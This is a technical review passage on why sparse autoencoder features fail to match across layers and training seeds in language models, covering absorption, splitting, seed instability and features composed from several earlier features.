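Near-ties are likely when a dictionary has more features than the data needs. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) built artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 features on it. Each SAE recovered the known features well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but SAEs trained from different seeds matched each other with an average of only 0.77. They explain that several learned features can fit the same known feature about equally well, so different runs learn different ones.

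One-to-one matching can leave a target unmatched by direction when its best candidate is assigned to another target, but this seems rare. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs trained on the same layer and found that the vast majority of features had the same cosine under one-to-one matching as under top-1 matching. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also tried both rules and found that the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%.

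### Predecessors just below their threshold

In a JumpReLU SAE, a predecessor whose input is just below its threshold is inactive, so matching by activity misses it, although matching by direction still finds it. This can happen often even when the predecessor's input is usually well above the threshold. For example, if the input on tokens where the target is active is normally distributed with a mean of 1.5 times the threshold and a standard deviation of half the threshold, the predecessor is inactive on 16% of those tokens.

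TopK SAEs have a similar problem, but the cut-off depends on the other features. If an SAE keeps the 64 largest activations, a feature in 60th place becomes inactive when five others overtake it, even if its own value stays the same.

One could estimate how many of the "From nowhere" cases that Laptev and colleagues counted come from thresholds by recording how far each inactive predecessor's input fell below its threshold. Many inputs just below the threshold would point to threshold effects, while inputs near zero would suggest that the predecessor was unrelated to the target on that token.

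### Feature absorption

Feature absorption is a side effect of training SAEs to use few features at a time. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives the example of a dictionary that may have a general feature for words that start with S and a specific feature for "short". Both should be active on "short". But if the "short" feature's direction includes the "starts with S" direction, the general feature can stay inactive on that word, and the SAE can reconstruct the same vector with only one active feature.

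To see why training favours this, let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short", and suppose the SAE has to reconstruct $u+v$. With a separate feature for each, it needs two activations of 1, so $\lVert f\rVert_0$ and $\lVert f\rVert_1$ are both 2. With a single feature in the direction $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$, it needs one activation of $\sqrt{2}$. This lowers $\lVert f\rVert_0$ to 1 and $\lVert f\rVert_1$ to about 1.41, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

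Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four known features and an SAE of the same size. When the known features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE's feature for the general one was inactive whenever the specific one was present, and the direction of its feature for the specific one became a mixture of the two.

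They also found absorption in Gemma 2 2B. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a word's first letter from the residual stream. In one layer 3 SAE, feature 6510 aligns with the probe's direction for S and is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe's direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount along that direction.

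The researchers then tested whether the model uses this component. Setting feature 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter of "short" far more than removing any other feature. After they removed the component along the probe's direction from feature 1085, setting the rest of the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that feature 1085 had taken over marking the first letter.

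"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language model SAE it tested, including hundreds of published ones. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The paper's measure probably understates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature has clearly taken over.

#### How absorption affects matching

Absorption makes matching fail when the SAEs of two layers absorb different words. Suppose layer 4 has a "starts with S" feature that is active on "short", and its predecessor is feature 6510 in layer 3. The two may have almost the same direction, but the predecessor is inactive on "short". If the MLP and attention predecessors are inactive too, the layer 4 feature has no match by activity on this token.

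The effect on matching by direction is usually smaller. In the experiment with known features, the general feature kept its direction and only the specific one changed. In the calculation above, the specific feature's cosine with a version that absorbed nothing is 0.71, which is close to common cut-offs. If it absorbed two general features of equal strength, the cosine would be 0.58.

Feature 1085's absorbed component is much smaller than that. Removing its component along the probe's direction would leave a direction with a cosine of 0.99 to the original. Absorbing one first-letter feature therefore barely affects matching by direction, although a feature that absorbed many general features could still fall below the cut-off.

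### Feature splitting

Two SAEs may also divide the same concept at different levels of detail. In a layer 0 SAE of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with an uppercase "L". If the next layer has one feature for both, top-1 matching can assign it only one of the two as its predecessor. If it is matched to the lowercase feature, its predecessor is inactive on every word starting with a capital "L".

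Whether splitting also makes a feature unmatched by direction depends on how similar the parts are. Suppose that the later direction is the normalised sum of $m$ earlier directions of unit length, and that each pair of these has a cosine of $s$. The later feature's cosine with any one of them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)s}{m}}.$$

For two parts with $s=0.5$, this cosine similarity is 0.87, which is above most cut-offs. For four perpendicular parts it is 0.5, so a rule that requires 0.7 would find no match. Matching rules therefore miss closely related parts mainly when they compare activity, but they can miss unrelated parts when they compare directions too.

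Splitting varies with sparsity as well as width, and Chanin and colleagues found more of it in sparser SAEs. Two layers' SAEs may therefore split concepts differently, even at the same width, if one has more active features than the other. The number of active features differs between SAEs in the early layers of Gemma Scope, for example.

### Two SAEs trained on the same layer

In all the errors above, the earlier dictionary contains a counterpart in some form. Sometimes it has no counterpart because the features a dictionary learns vary between training runs. The target then has no match by direction, and usually none by activity either, since the nearest candidate is an unrelated feature.

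Paulo and Belrose measured this with two TopK SAEs on an MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained both SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and varied only the random starting weights. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to match the features one-to-one, once by decoder vectors and once by encoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

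By this definition, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Both figures are far above the 4% that Borobia and colleagues found for SAEs trained on much less text, but most features still had no counterpart.

The cosines formed two clusters. Pairs in the high cluster, which the researchers call hits, had similar descriptions and were active in similar contexts. Pairs in the low cluster, which they call misses, were usually unrelated in meaning. Pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings agreed had an average cosine of 0.72, compared with 0.33 where they disagreed. Random directions would give a best cosine of about 0.16 for SAEs of this size, so many misses are closer than chance but much too far apart to be the same feature.

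An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported a shared fraction of 53% for what appears to be the same setup and definition. The figure for one pair of SAEs is therefore uncertain by at least ten percentage points. In both versions, a large share of features has no counterpart.

Training more SAEs produces counterparts for some of the unmatched features, but slowly. With nine SAEs, each trained from a different seed, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The trend suggested that some would remain unmatched, at least with a modest number of seeds.

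Many of these features are interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only this description could tell with 87% accuracy which texts activated the feature. The feature's assigned partner in the other SAE responds to characters inside longer words, and the two have a cosine similarity of 0.10. An interpretable feature may therefore not appear in another run, or in the dictionary of a neighbouring layer.

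#### What affects the overlap

Overlap between seeds fell as Paulo and Belrose made the SAEs wider or allowed more active features, and rose with longer training. An earlier EleutherAI blog post had suggested absorption and splitting as causes, because different seeds could absorb different words. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause, because it grows when fewer features are active and when training lasts longer, yet overlap between seeds also rose under both conditions.

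Dictionary reproducibility also varies by layer. In Pythia, overlap was lower in the early layers and the last layer than in the middle. Gerasimov and colleagues found that instability generally fell with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, though not in every Pythia setting. The poor matches that Balagansky and colleagues found in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B may therefore be partly due to less reproducible dictionaries.

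#### The shared seed of Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same random seed to initialise every SAE in Gemma Scope. SAEs of the same shape would then have started with the same directions in every layer, and many of those directions may have stayed similar across layers after training. Paulo and Belrose think the positive results of Balagansky and colleagues probably depend on this shared initialisation.

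If the autoencoders share a seed, features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B match better than they would with independent seeds, and fewer are unmatched. A feature's number may also carry some information, because two features with the same number in different layers may have started training from the same direction, even though nothing in the training loss links them.

#### Whether better training solves the problem

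Song and colleagues argue that SAE features don't have to vary between runs, and that researchers can achieve high consistency by choosing the right architecture and training it well. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on 500 million tokens, using the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia 160M. For each architecture, they chose the settings that gave the highest consistency across three runs.

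After one-to-one matching, feature pairs from TopK SAEs had an average cosine of about 0.80. This is an average rather than a share of features, so we cannot compare it directly with the 42% from Paulo and Belrose. Of these pairs, 83% had a cosine above 0.58. A language model rated the descriptions of sampled pairs from this group 8.3 out of 10 for similarity, compared with 1.7 for pairs whose cosine was below 0.12.

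Consistency depended strongly on how often a feature was active.

| Active tokens per million | Features | Average cosine with the partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Because frequent features dominate the "From nowhere" count, seed effects may explain less of it than the low overlap between dictionaries suggests. However, while the rarest features were also the least reproducible in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, a significant number of unmatched features were active more often than features that all nine SAEs shared.

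Gerasimov and colleagues measured how reproducible each feature was. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if some feature in that run had a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. The average chance of reappearing was about 75%. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

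As the researchers increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. Good training removes much of the seed problem, but some of it remained even with more text than Paulo and Belrose had used.

The studies disagree about which SAE architecture is most consistent. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were more consistent than standard ReLU ones, which had many rare, poorly matched features. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In the latter study, fewer than 1% of ReLU SAE features were unstable, but the ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance at a similar sparsity. Different measures and hyperparameter choices may explain the conflict. For JumpReLU, the type used in Gemma Scope, Gerasimov and colleagues found that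 about 3% to 5% of features were unstable and 60% to 62% were stable.

#### What an unstable feature represents

An unstable feature need not be noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one run lay in a subspace with fewer effective dimensions than that of the stable ones, and that the main directions of this subspace also described the unstable features of other runs well. Different seeds seem to cover the same subspace with different sets of directions.

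An experiment tested this with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the features they learned in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it explains every unstable feature in a language model. Where it applies, matching single features will produce a miss even though both dictionaries cover the same information.

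### Different data and poorly trained dictionaries

These seed comparisons use the same training text, so they don't show how many more features would go unmatched if the text differed. An SAE is unlikely to learn a good feature for Python code if its training text contains almost none. A Python feature from another SAE that was trained on code could then have no match by either direction or activity. This is a particular risk when researchers combine SAEs from different sources.

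Laptev and colleagues added their own attention SAEs to Gemma Scope. They followed the Gemma Scope training procedure, but suspect that poor training made active attention predecessors rare. A feature missing from the attention dictionary would also lower $s^{(A)}$, so its absence could affect both kinds of matching.

They also consider that attention may really play a small part, because Llama Scope shows a slightly similar pattern, although active attention predecessors were common there. Gemma Scope's shared seed may also have put attention at a disadvantage, even if the new attention SAEs were trained equally well, because the residual and MLP dictionaries had the same starting point and the attention SAEs probably did not.

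Retraining the attention SAEs from another seed would help show whether the low attention counts come from poor training or from the model. Poor training would be a likely cause if the two runs agreed much less than two runs of residual SAEs of the same width do. If they agreed equally well, the low counts would be easier to attribute to the model.

### Whether similar directions have the same effect

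A cosine cut-off can reject a pair of features that do the same job or accept a pair that don't. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured both errors in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs on the same layer from different seeds, sampled 128 features from each, and paired each sampled feature with its one-to-one match in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

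Li then removed each feature's contribution from the layer, let the model continue and recorded the change in its output. Removing the matched feature gave a second change. If $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are the two changes, the pair passed when

$$\frac{\sum\lVert \delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert \delta\rVert^2}\le 0.25,$$

with both sums running over a set of test images. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. When Li shuffled the matches at random, none did.

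Li tried to predict these results from directions alone. The cosine rule predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. Li had fitted both thresholds in a separate setting.

| Setting | Pairs that passed | Passes predicted by the cosine rule | Wrongly predicted to pass | Wrongly predicted to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 | 255 | 4 | 53 |
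| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 | 993 | 1 | 65 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half width | 1,790 | 1,734 | 15 | 71 |

The rule was wrong in less than 2% of the cases where it predicted that two features would have the same effect. It more often rejected pairs that did have the same effect, missing 17% of them at DINOv2 layer 6, and 6% and 4% in the other two settings.

Relaxing the rule to 0.7 for both cosines removed these misses, because no pair below this threshold passed in any of the three settings. But it also let in many false matches. At DINOv2 layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs above the threshold (41%) failed, compared with 21% for SigLIP and 11% for the half-width setting.

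The reason is partly geometric. Let $c$ be the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. Li shows that the relative squared difference between what the features add at the layer itself is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho.$$

For given $c$ and $\rho$, this difference is smallest at $r=c\rho$, where it equals $1-c^2\rho^2$. It can fall to 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 has a difference of at least 0.51 at this point, even if its activations are perfectly proportional. Later layers can change the difference, but a pair that starts with such a large one is unlikely to pass at the output.

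These results also suggest that picking the wrong candidate was not the main problem. When Li searched for combinations of up to eight features of the other SAE that could imitate the removed one, the number of passes rose only from 1,790 to 1,795 in the half-width setting and did not rise at DINOv2 layer 6. A weighted sum of all of the other SAE's features did slightly better overall, but it made at most 11 of the pairs below the 0.7 level pass in any setting.

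This fits with the shared subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found, because two sets of features can span the same directions and still be active on different tokens. However, Li's SAEs were small and trained on only about a million tokens. At DINOv2 layer 6, an average of 552 features were active per token, many more than in most language model SAEs. The exact error rates therefore may not apply to language models, or to features from neighbouring layers.

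### Estimating the share of misses due to error

Comparing same-layer SAEs gives a baseline for the misses between layers. The procedure needs three SAEs with the same width, sparsity, architecture and training text:

1. Train SAE A and SAE B on layer $L$, and SAE C on layer $L-1$. SAE A must have a different seed from the other two.
2. Match the features of A with those of B, and record the share $m_0$ that has no match.
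3. Match the features of A with those of C, using the same rule and cut-off, and record the share $m_1$ that has no match.

Let $g$ be the share of A's features that really have no one-to-one counterpart in the layer before. If the rule misses existing counterparts equally often in both comparisons, then

$$m_1 = g + (1-g)\,m_0, \qquad g=\frac{m_1-m_0}{1-m_0}.$$

The share of misses between layers that is due to error is $(1-g)\,m_0/m_1$.

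The result is sensitive to the baseline, $m_0$. The GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues had an average reappearance rate of 75%, so $m_0$ was about 0.25. If, for example, 40% of the features had no match in the previous layer, $g$ would be 0.2 and half of the misses would be errors. With a baseline of 0.10, $g$ would be 0.33 and only a sixth of the misses would be errors.

We can make the same comparison for activity by checking whether the top-1 match in B of each active feature of A is active on the same token, and then doing the same with C. This baseline includes near-ties, threshold effects, and the absorption and splitting that differ between seeds. We should compare it only with the residual stream predecessor, because B provides one candidate and the "From nowhere" group depends on three.

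A fair test needs new SAEs, because Gemma Scope's all have the same seed and so cannot provide the baseline miss rate, $m_0$. Combining their miss rate between layers, $m_1$, with a baseline from independent seeds would also be misleading, because the shared seed lowers $m_1$ but not $m_0$. Matching errors would then seem to explain too many of the misses, and $m_1$ could even be lower than $m_0$.

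Even then, the baseline leaves out some errors that arise only between layers, such as those caused by SAEs with different sparsity. The formula also assumes that a feature's chance of reappearing in another run is unrelated to whether it has a counterpart in the previous layer. This is doubtful because Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 that features with a match in the next layer were mostly stable. That may be because unstable features are hard to match anywhere, or because they belong to a single layer.

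Using several seeds helps with this problem because, with enough runs on layer $L$, we can identify the stable features and look for counterparts only for those. If a feature reappears in at least 95% of runs on its own layer but in almost none on the layer before, the random seed is an unlikely explanation. The feature may be new, combine several earlier features, or have changed direction.

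## Features formed from several earlier features

Features in one layer can together completely explain a feature in the next layer, even if none of them matches it. Each of these earlier features, which we can call the later feature's parents, may resemble it only moderately.

### How the cosine falls with the number of parents

Suppose that a target's direction $d$ is an equal sum of $n$ parents $p_1,\dots,p_n$, all of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The earlier formula for feature splitting then reduces to

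$$d\cdot p_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The target's cosine with each parent is 0.71 for two parents, 0.58 for three and 0.50 for four. A cut-off of 0.7 narrowly accepts the target with two parents and rejects those with three or four, although the parents account for all of the target's squared length in every case.

The closest match is weakest when the parents have equal weights. With weights $w_i$, each parent's cosine with the target equals its weight, and the squared cosines add up to 1, so the largest cosine is at least $1/\sqrt{n}$. A target with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33 has a match at 0.8, and top-1 matching misses only the two parents with smaller weights. Two perpendicular parents explain a share of the target's squared length equal to the sum of their squared cosines. That share is nearly 98% if both cosines are just below 0.7, and less than 32% if both are below 0.4.

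Real parents need not be perpendicular. If their cosines with the target are $a$ and $b$, and their cosine with each other is $\rho$, the share of the target's squared length that they explain together is

$$R^2=\frac{a^2+b^2-2ab\rho}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The square root of this share is the target's cosine with the best weighted sum of the two parents. When $\rho=0$, the formula reduces to $a^2+b^2$. When $\rho$ is positive, the parents overlap, and adding their separate shares usually counts part of the target twice.

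Matching a feature to a weighted sum of earlier features means little if the sum includes too many of them. A dictionary of 16,384 features in a 2,304-dimensional space almost certainly contains 2,304 linearly independent directions, so some weighted sum of them reproduces any target exactly, even one unrelated to the previous layer. The same caution applies to learned maps between dictionaries, which can give a target many small weights.

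When two perpendicular parent features are active with strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$, they contribute $\alpha p_1+\beta p_2$. The direction of this vector depends on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$, and it turns by 37 degrees as the ratio goes from 1:2 to 2:1. An SAE feature has one fixed direction, so it represents the sum well only if the ratio stays roughly constant.

### Two examples from Gemma 2 2B

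Laptev and colleagues describe two likely combinations in the chain of particle physics features that includes the earlier layer 7 example. The descriptions below come from Neuronpedia, and the last column assumes that the two parent features are perpendicular.

| Target | Parent in the residual stream | Parent in the MLP output | $s^{(R)}$ | $s^{(M)}$ | Joint cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, feature 16335: particle physics measurements | dark matter detection and experimental setups | datasets and classification | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
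| Layer 17, feature 8130: gauge bosons and their interactions | terms and metrics from particle physics experiments | gauge theories and theoretical concepts | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

In the layer 17 example, the MLP parent alone explains 62% of the target's squared length, and both parents together explain 85%. In the layer 7 example, the residual parent adds less, raising the share from 67% to 76%. A matching rule that used only the previous residual stream, with a cut-off of 0.5, would count both targets as unmatched. If the rule also used the MLP dictionary, it would match both targets to their MLP parents but leave out what they share with the previous residual stream.

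Laptev and colleagues do not report the cosine between the two parents, and the joint cosines depend on it. If it were 0.3 in both cases, the joint cosines would fall to 0.82 and 0.83, and the layer 7 target would be no closer to the pair than to the MLP parent alone. At a cosine of 0.37 in layer 7 or 0.61 in layer 17, the residual parent would add nothing, because its whole resemblance to the target would come from its resemblance to the MLP parent. A slightly negative cosine would raise the joint cosines, and at −0.16 the two parents would explain the layer 17 target completely. The dictionaries are public, so a single inner product for each example would give the missing value.

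The researchers think that in both layers the MLP added new meaning to an existing feature, and they call the layer 17 target "processed" as well. They suggest that in layer 7 the MLP may also have replaced a vaguer theme of experimentation. Between the two layers, $s^{(R)}$ is high and $s^{(M)}$ is low, which fits a feature that stays much the same until another block modifies it. But the evidence consists of weights and short descriptions, and the same cosines would arise if the MLP had rotated an existing feature by adding a vector to it.

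### Sums and conjunctions

When a target feature is a sum of its parents, its direction lies in the span of theirs. An MLP can also combine features and write the result in a direction with no component along theirs. Suppose a neuron computes $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1.5)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the strengths of two earlier features, and writes its output in a new direction $v$. The neuron outputs 0 if only one feature is present with strength 1, and 0.5 if both are. The new feature is therefore a conjunction of its parents. If $v$ is perpendicular to both parents' directions, the new feature has a cosine of 0 with each parent and with every sum of the two.

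Searching the previous residual stream for similar directions would not reveal these parents. The MLP dictionary may contain $v$, in which case $s^{(M)}$ is high and Laptev and colleagues would class the feature as newborn. If the MLP dictionary splits $v$ among several features, all three scores can be low.

#### Logic gates in GPT-2 small

Conjunctions can still show up in feature activity. Balcells and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for features with exactly two strong neighbours in the previous layer and found some that resemble logic gates. They interpreted the two neighbours as an AND gate if both had a necessity of at least 0.999. For example, a layer 2 feature for Estonia depends on a layer 1 feature for Baltic places and another for place names (especially Estonia) and people in legal matters. Similarly, a feature for lamb depends on one for sheep and similar animals and another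 for the word "Lamb". They interpreted the neighbours as an OR gate if both had a sufficiency of at least 0.999. For example, a feature for organisations with "Life" in their name and another for terms like MetLife Stadium and Half-Life both lead to a general feature for "Life".

The AND examples show only that the target is rarely active without both parents. If each parent has a necessity of 0.999, both are active on at least 99.8% of the tokens where the target is active. But the target may still be inactive on most of the tokens where both parents are active. For example, if both parents are active together on 1,000 tokens, and the target is active on 100 of these and nowhere else, both necessities are 1 even though the target is active on only 10% of the tokens the parents share. Showing that the target acts as an AND gate also requires a high joint sufficiency, which is the share of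 tokens with both parents active on which the target is active too.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of parents grows. With ten parents, each with a necessity of 0.99, we know only that all ten are active on at least 90% of the target's tokens. Balcells and colleagues also tried to find gates using Pearson correlation and Jaccard similarity, but the results made less sense. One result linked a feature for party names (especially the Republican Party) and a feature for events (possibly including the word "party") to a later feature for the Communist Party.

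#### Removing the parents

Removing either predecessor of a feature deactivates it if the feature is a conjunction, but only weakens it if the feature is a sum. Laptev and colleagues tested this at layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B by subtracting a predecessor's contribution and letting the model continue. Removing one predecessor reduced the target feature's activation less when the target had several active predecessors than when it had only one. In most cases, they had to remove all of the predecessors to deactivate the target.

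This looks more like addition, or like several predecessors that can each activate the target, than like strict conjunction. The target often stayed active after its three assigned predecessors had become inactive, so it must have had other sources. The experiment excluded the "From nowhere" group because its members had no active predecessor to remove. Conjunctions may be more common in that group.

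### The transition atlas

Droste and colleagues searched directly for target features that each depend on two features from different places in the model. Their transition atlas is a list of triples $s+u\rightarrow t$. The state feature $s$ is in the residual stream before a layer, the update feature $u$ is in the layer's MLP output, and the target $t$ is in the residual stream after the layer. The main run covers layer 8 of Pythia-160M. For each of the three places, they trained a TopK SAE with 33,024 features, 100 of them active per token, on 8 billion tokens.

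They then ran 20 million tokens through the model and kept the 64 strongest features per token. To see which targets the MLP affects, they encoded the stream after the layer twice with the same SAE, once unchanged and once with the MLP output subtracted. The difference in a target's activation, $\Delta z_t$, is the change the MLP causes. Testing every triple would take too long, so on each token they kept only those with the largest values of $|z_s\,z_u\,\Delta z_t|$, where $z_s$ and $z_u$ are the activations of $s$ and $u$. This produced 199 million triples. Further filtering, which mainly removed triples that occurred too rarely, left 262,735.

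An interaction score measures whether a target is more active when both features are present than their separate effects would predict. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero, it is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t\mid s,u]-\mathbb{E}[z_t\mid s]-\mathbb{E}[z_t\mid u]+\mathbb{E}[z_t]}{\mathrm{std}(z_t)},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[z_t\mid s,u]$ is the target's average activation on tokens where both $s$ and $u$ are active.

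Because the score is only a correlation, the researchers also intervened. On tokens where both features were active, they subtracted the update feature's contribution from the MLP output, encoded the resulting stream again and recorded the target's new activation $\tilde z_t$. The ablation effect is

$$A_z=\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t\mid s,u]-\mathbb{E}[\tilde z_t\mid s,u]}{\mathrm{std}(z_t)}.$$

They called a triple strong if $|A_z|\ge 2$, meaning that removing $u$ raised or lowered the target by at least two of its standard deviations. They also ran a more limited test on Gemma-3-4B with ready-made SAEs.

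| | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples after filtering | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested by ablation | 262,735 | 30,000 (highest-ranked) |
| Strong triples | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong, with both cosines below 0.7 | 33,550 (88.0%) | 6,506 (53.6%) |
| Strong, with both cosines below 0.4 | 23,677 (62.1%) | 2,291 (18.9%) |

The two cosines compare the target with the state feature and with the update feature. In Pythia, most strong triples had a state–target cosine near zero and a moderate update–target cosine, so the state feature usually contributes almost nothing to the target's direction. The triples with both cosines below 0.4 are also hard to explain as sums of just these two features, because if the two were perpendicular, they would account for less than a third of the target's squared length.

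High cosines are nevertheless a good sign of influence. Of the 3,211 Pythia triples with an update–target cosine of at least 0.7, 2,254 (70.2%) were strong, compared with about 14% of the rest. At a cut-off of 0.5, the share was still 66.2%. However, only 6% of all strong triples had a cosine of at least 0.7.

Cosine similarity did better in Gemma. The 30,000 triples with the highest update–target cosines included 68.2% of the strong triples the researchers had found, while a ranking by state–target cosine included only 13.8%. Because the researchers tested only the highest-ranked candidates, these figures may not apply to the rest of the Gemma atlas. We can't tell whether the difference between the models comes from this selection, from the SAEs or from the models themselves.

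#### Shares of triples and shares of features

The 88.0% is a share of triples, and one target can appear in many triples, so it doesn't mean that 88% of features have no match. Suppose ten update features affect the same target, one with a cosine of 0.9 and nine with cosines of about 0.2, and all ten occur together with a state feature whose direction is unrelated to the target's. Nine of the ten triples then have two low cosines and fall below the cut-off, but the target still has a match, because top-1 matching finds the predecessor at 0.9.

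Counting features would require finding the highest cosine between each target in a strong triple and any feature in the two earlier dictionaries. Targets without a high cosine would be unmatched by direction despite having a known influence. This count would connect the atlas to the counts of unmatched features, which the published shares alone cannot do.

#### What a strong effect establishes

A strong ablation effect shows that the update feature matters, but it doesn't show that the target also requires the state feature. The table shows a hypothetical case in which $s$ and $u$ are each active on 10% of tokens, independently of each other and always with strength 1.

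| How the target depends on $s$ and $u$ | Interaction score | Effect of removing $u$ ($A_z$) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum: $t=s+u$ | 0 | 2.4 |
| Update only: $t=u$ | 0 | 3.3 |
| Conjunction: $t=1$ if both are active | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Either one: $t=1$ if at least one is active | −2.1 | 0 |

Removing $u$ has a strong effect in three of the four cases, including the one where $s$ is not involved. In Pythia, the researchers tested every filtered triple regardless of its interaction score, so the 38,125 strong triples may include all three of these cases. A frequent and strongly active state feature could appear in many triples just because it is active on the same tokens.

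In a smaller experiment, Droste and colleagues removed the state feature $s$ and measured the effect on $u$. Of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 91.9% had an effect of at least two standard deviations, with a median of 40.6. The MLP's output therefore often depends heavily on the state feature. But they did not test whether removing $s$ changed the target $t$, so the results also fit a chain in which $s$ influences $u$ and only $u$ influences $t$.

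Some effects counted as strong may be small. If the standard deviation covers all tokens, as the formula suggests, it is very small for a rare feature. For a feature that is active on one token in 1,000, always with the same strength, the standard deviation is about 3% of that strength, so a drop of just over 6% would count as strong.

The ablation also cannot detect a conjunction that the model computes within the triple. The researchers removed $u$ after the MLP had computed it, when all that remains is to add the MLP's output to the stream. The only nonlinear step left is the SAE's choice of the 100 strongest features. If the model combines features nonlinearly, it does so earlier, when the MLP computes $u$. Many of the cosines may instead be low because they compare decoder directions, while the target's encoder vector determines whether $u$ activates it.

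### Combinations created by the SAE

A combined feature may not reflect anything the model does, because SAEs sometimes merge features that are separate in the data. The clearest evidence of this comes from toy models, where researchers know the true features.

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a tiny model that stores four features in two dimensions. The features can be thought of as two colours and two shapes, and every input has one of each. The SAEs mostly learned combinations such as "red triangle" instead of the separate colours and shapes. Changing the learning rate and the sparsity penalty by two orders of magnitude did not reliably prevent this. The SAEs learned the separate features more often when 75% of inputs were changed to contain only one feature, but still not consistently. They learn combinations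 because activating one SAE feature instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty, which is also the cause of absorption.

Commenters on the post objected that the combinations describe the data as well as the original four features do, because every input in the main experiments pairs a colour with a shape, and that the SAEs therefore lost no information by learning the combinations. Anders replied that in a language model it might be much harder to recover the original features from their combinations. The example is also unusually small, since two sets of two features give four combinations, as many as there are features. Two sets of 100 would give 10,000 combinations of only 200 features, and each combination would be rare. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to find the true features in such cases.

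#### Too few active features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that SAEs also mix features when researchers allow too few features to be active. In one experiment, an average of two out of five known features were active at a time, and one of the five (the shared feature) tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an average of two active features recovered all five. When they reduced the average to 1.8, the SAE's features for the other four each took on a component of the shared feature, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the shared feature instead tended not to occur with the others, the component was negative.

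The mixing improves reconstruction. In a larger toy model with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE limited to five active features had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a correct dictionary under the same limit. The researchers also prove that when the limit is too low, training can always reduce the error by moving away from the correct dictionary.

A dictionary that is too narrow can have a similar effect. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that an SAE with room for only one of two correlated features mixed them under a weak sparsity penalty but learned one correctly under a strong penalty. An SAE with enough features learned both.

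Many small components can together make a target match poorly. If a target consists of one true feature plus 25 others, all perpendicular and each with a fifth of its weight, the cosine with the true feature is $1/\sqrt{1+25\times 0.04}=0.71$. The target then looks like a combination of 26 earlier features, although the model may have passed the main one on unchanged. This is mainly a problem when the two layers' SAEs mix features differently, because the target still matches well if the previous layer's SAE contains the same mixture.

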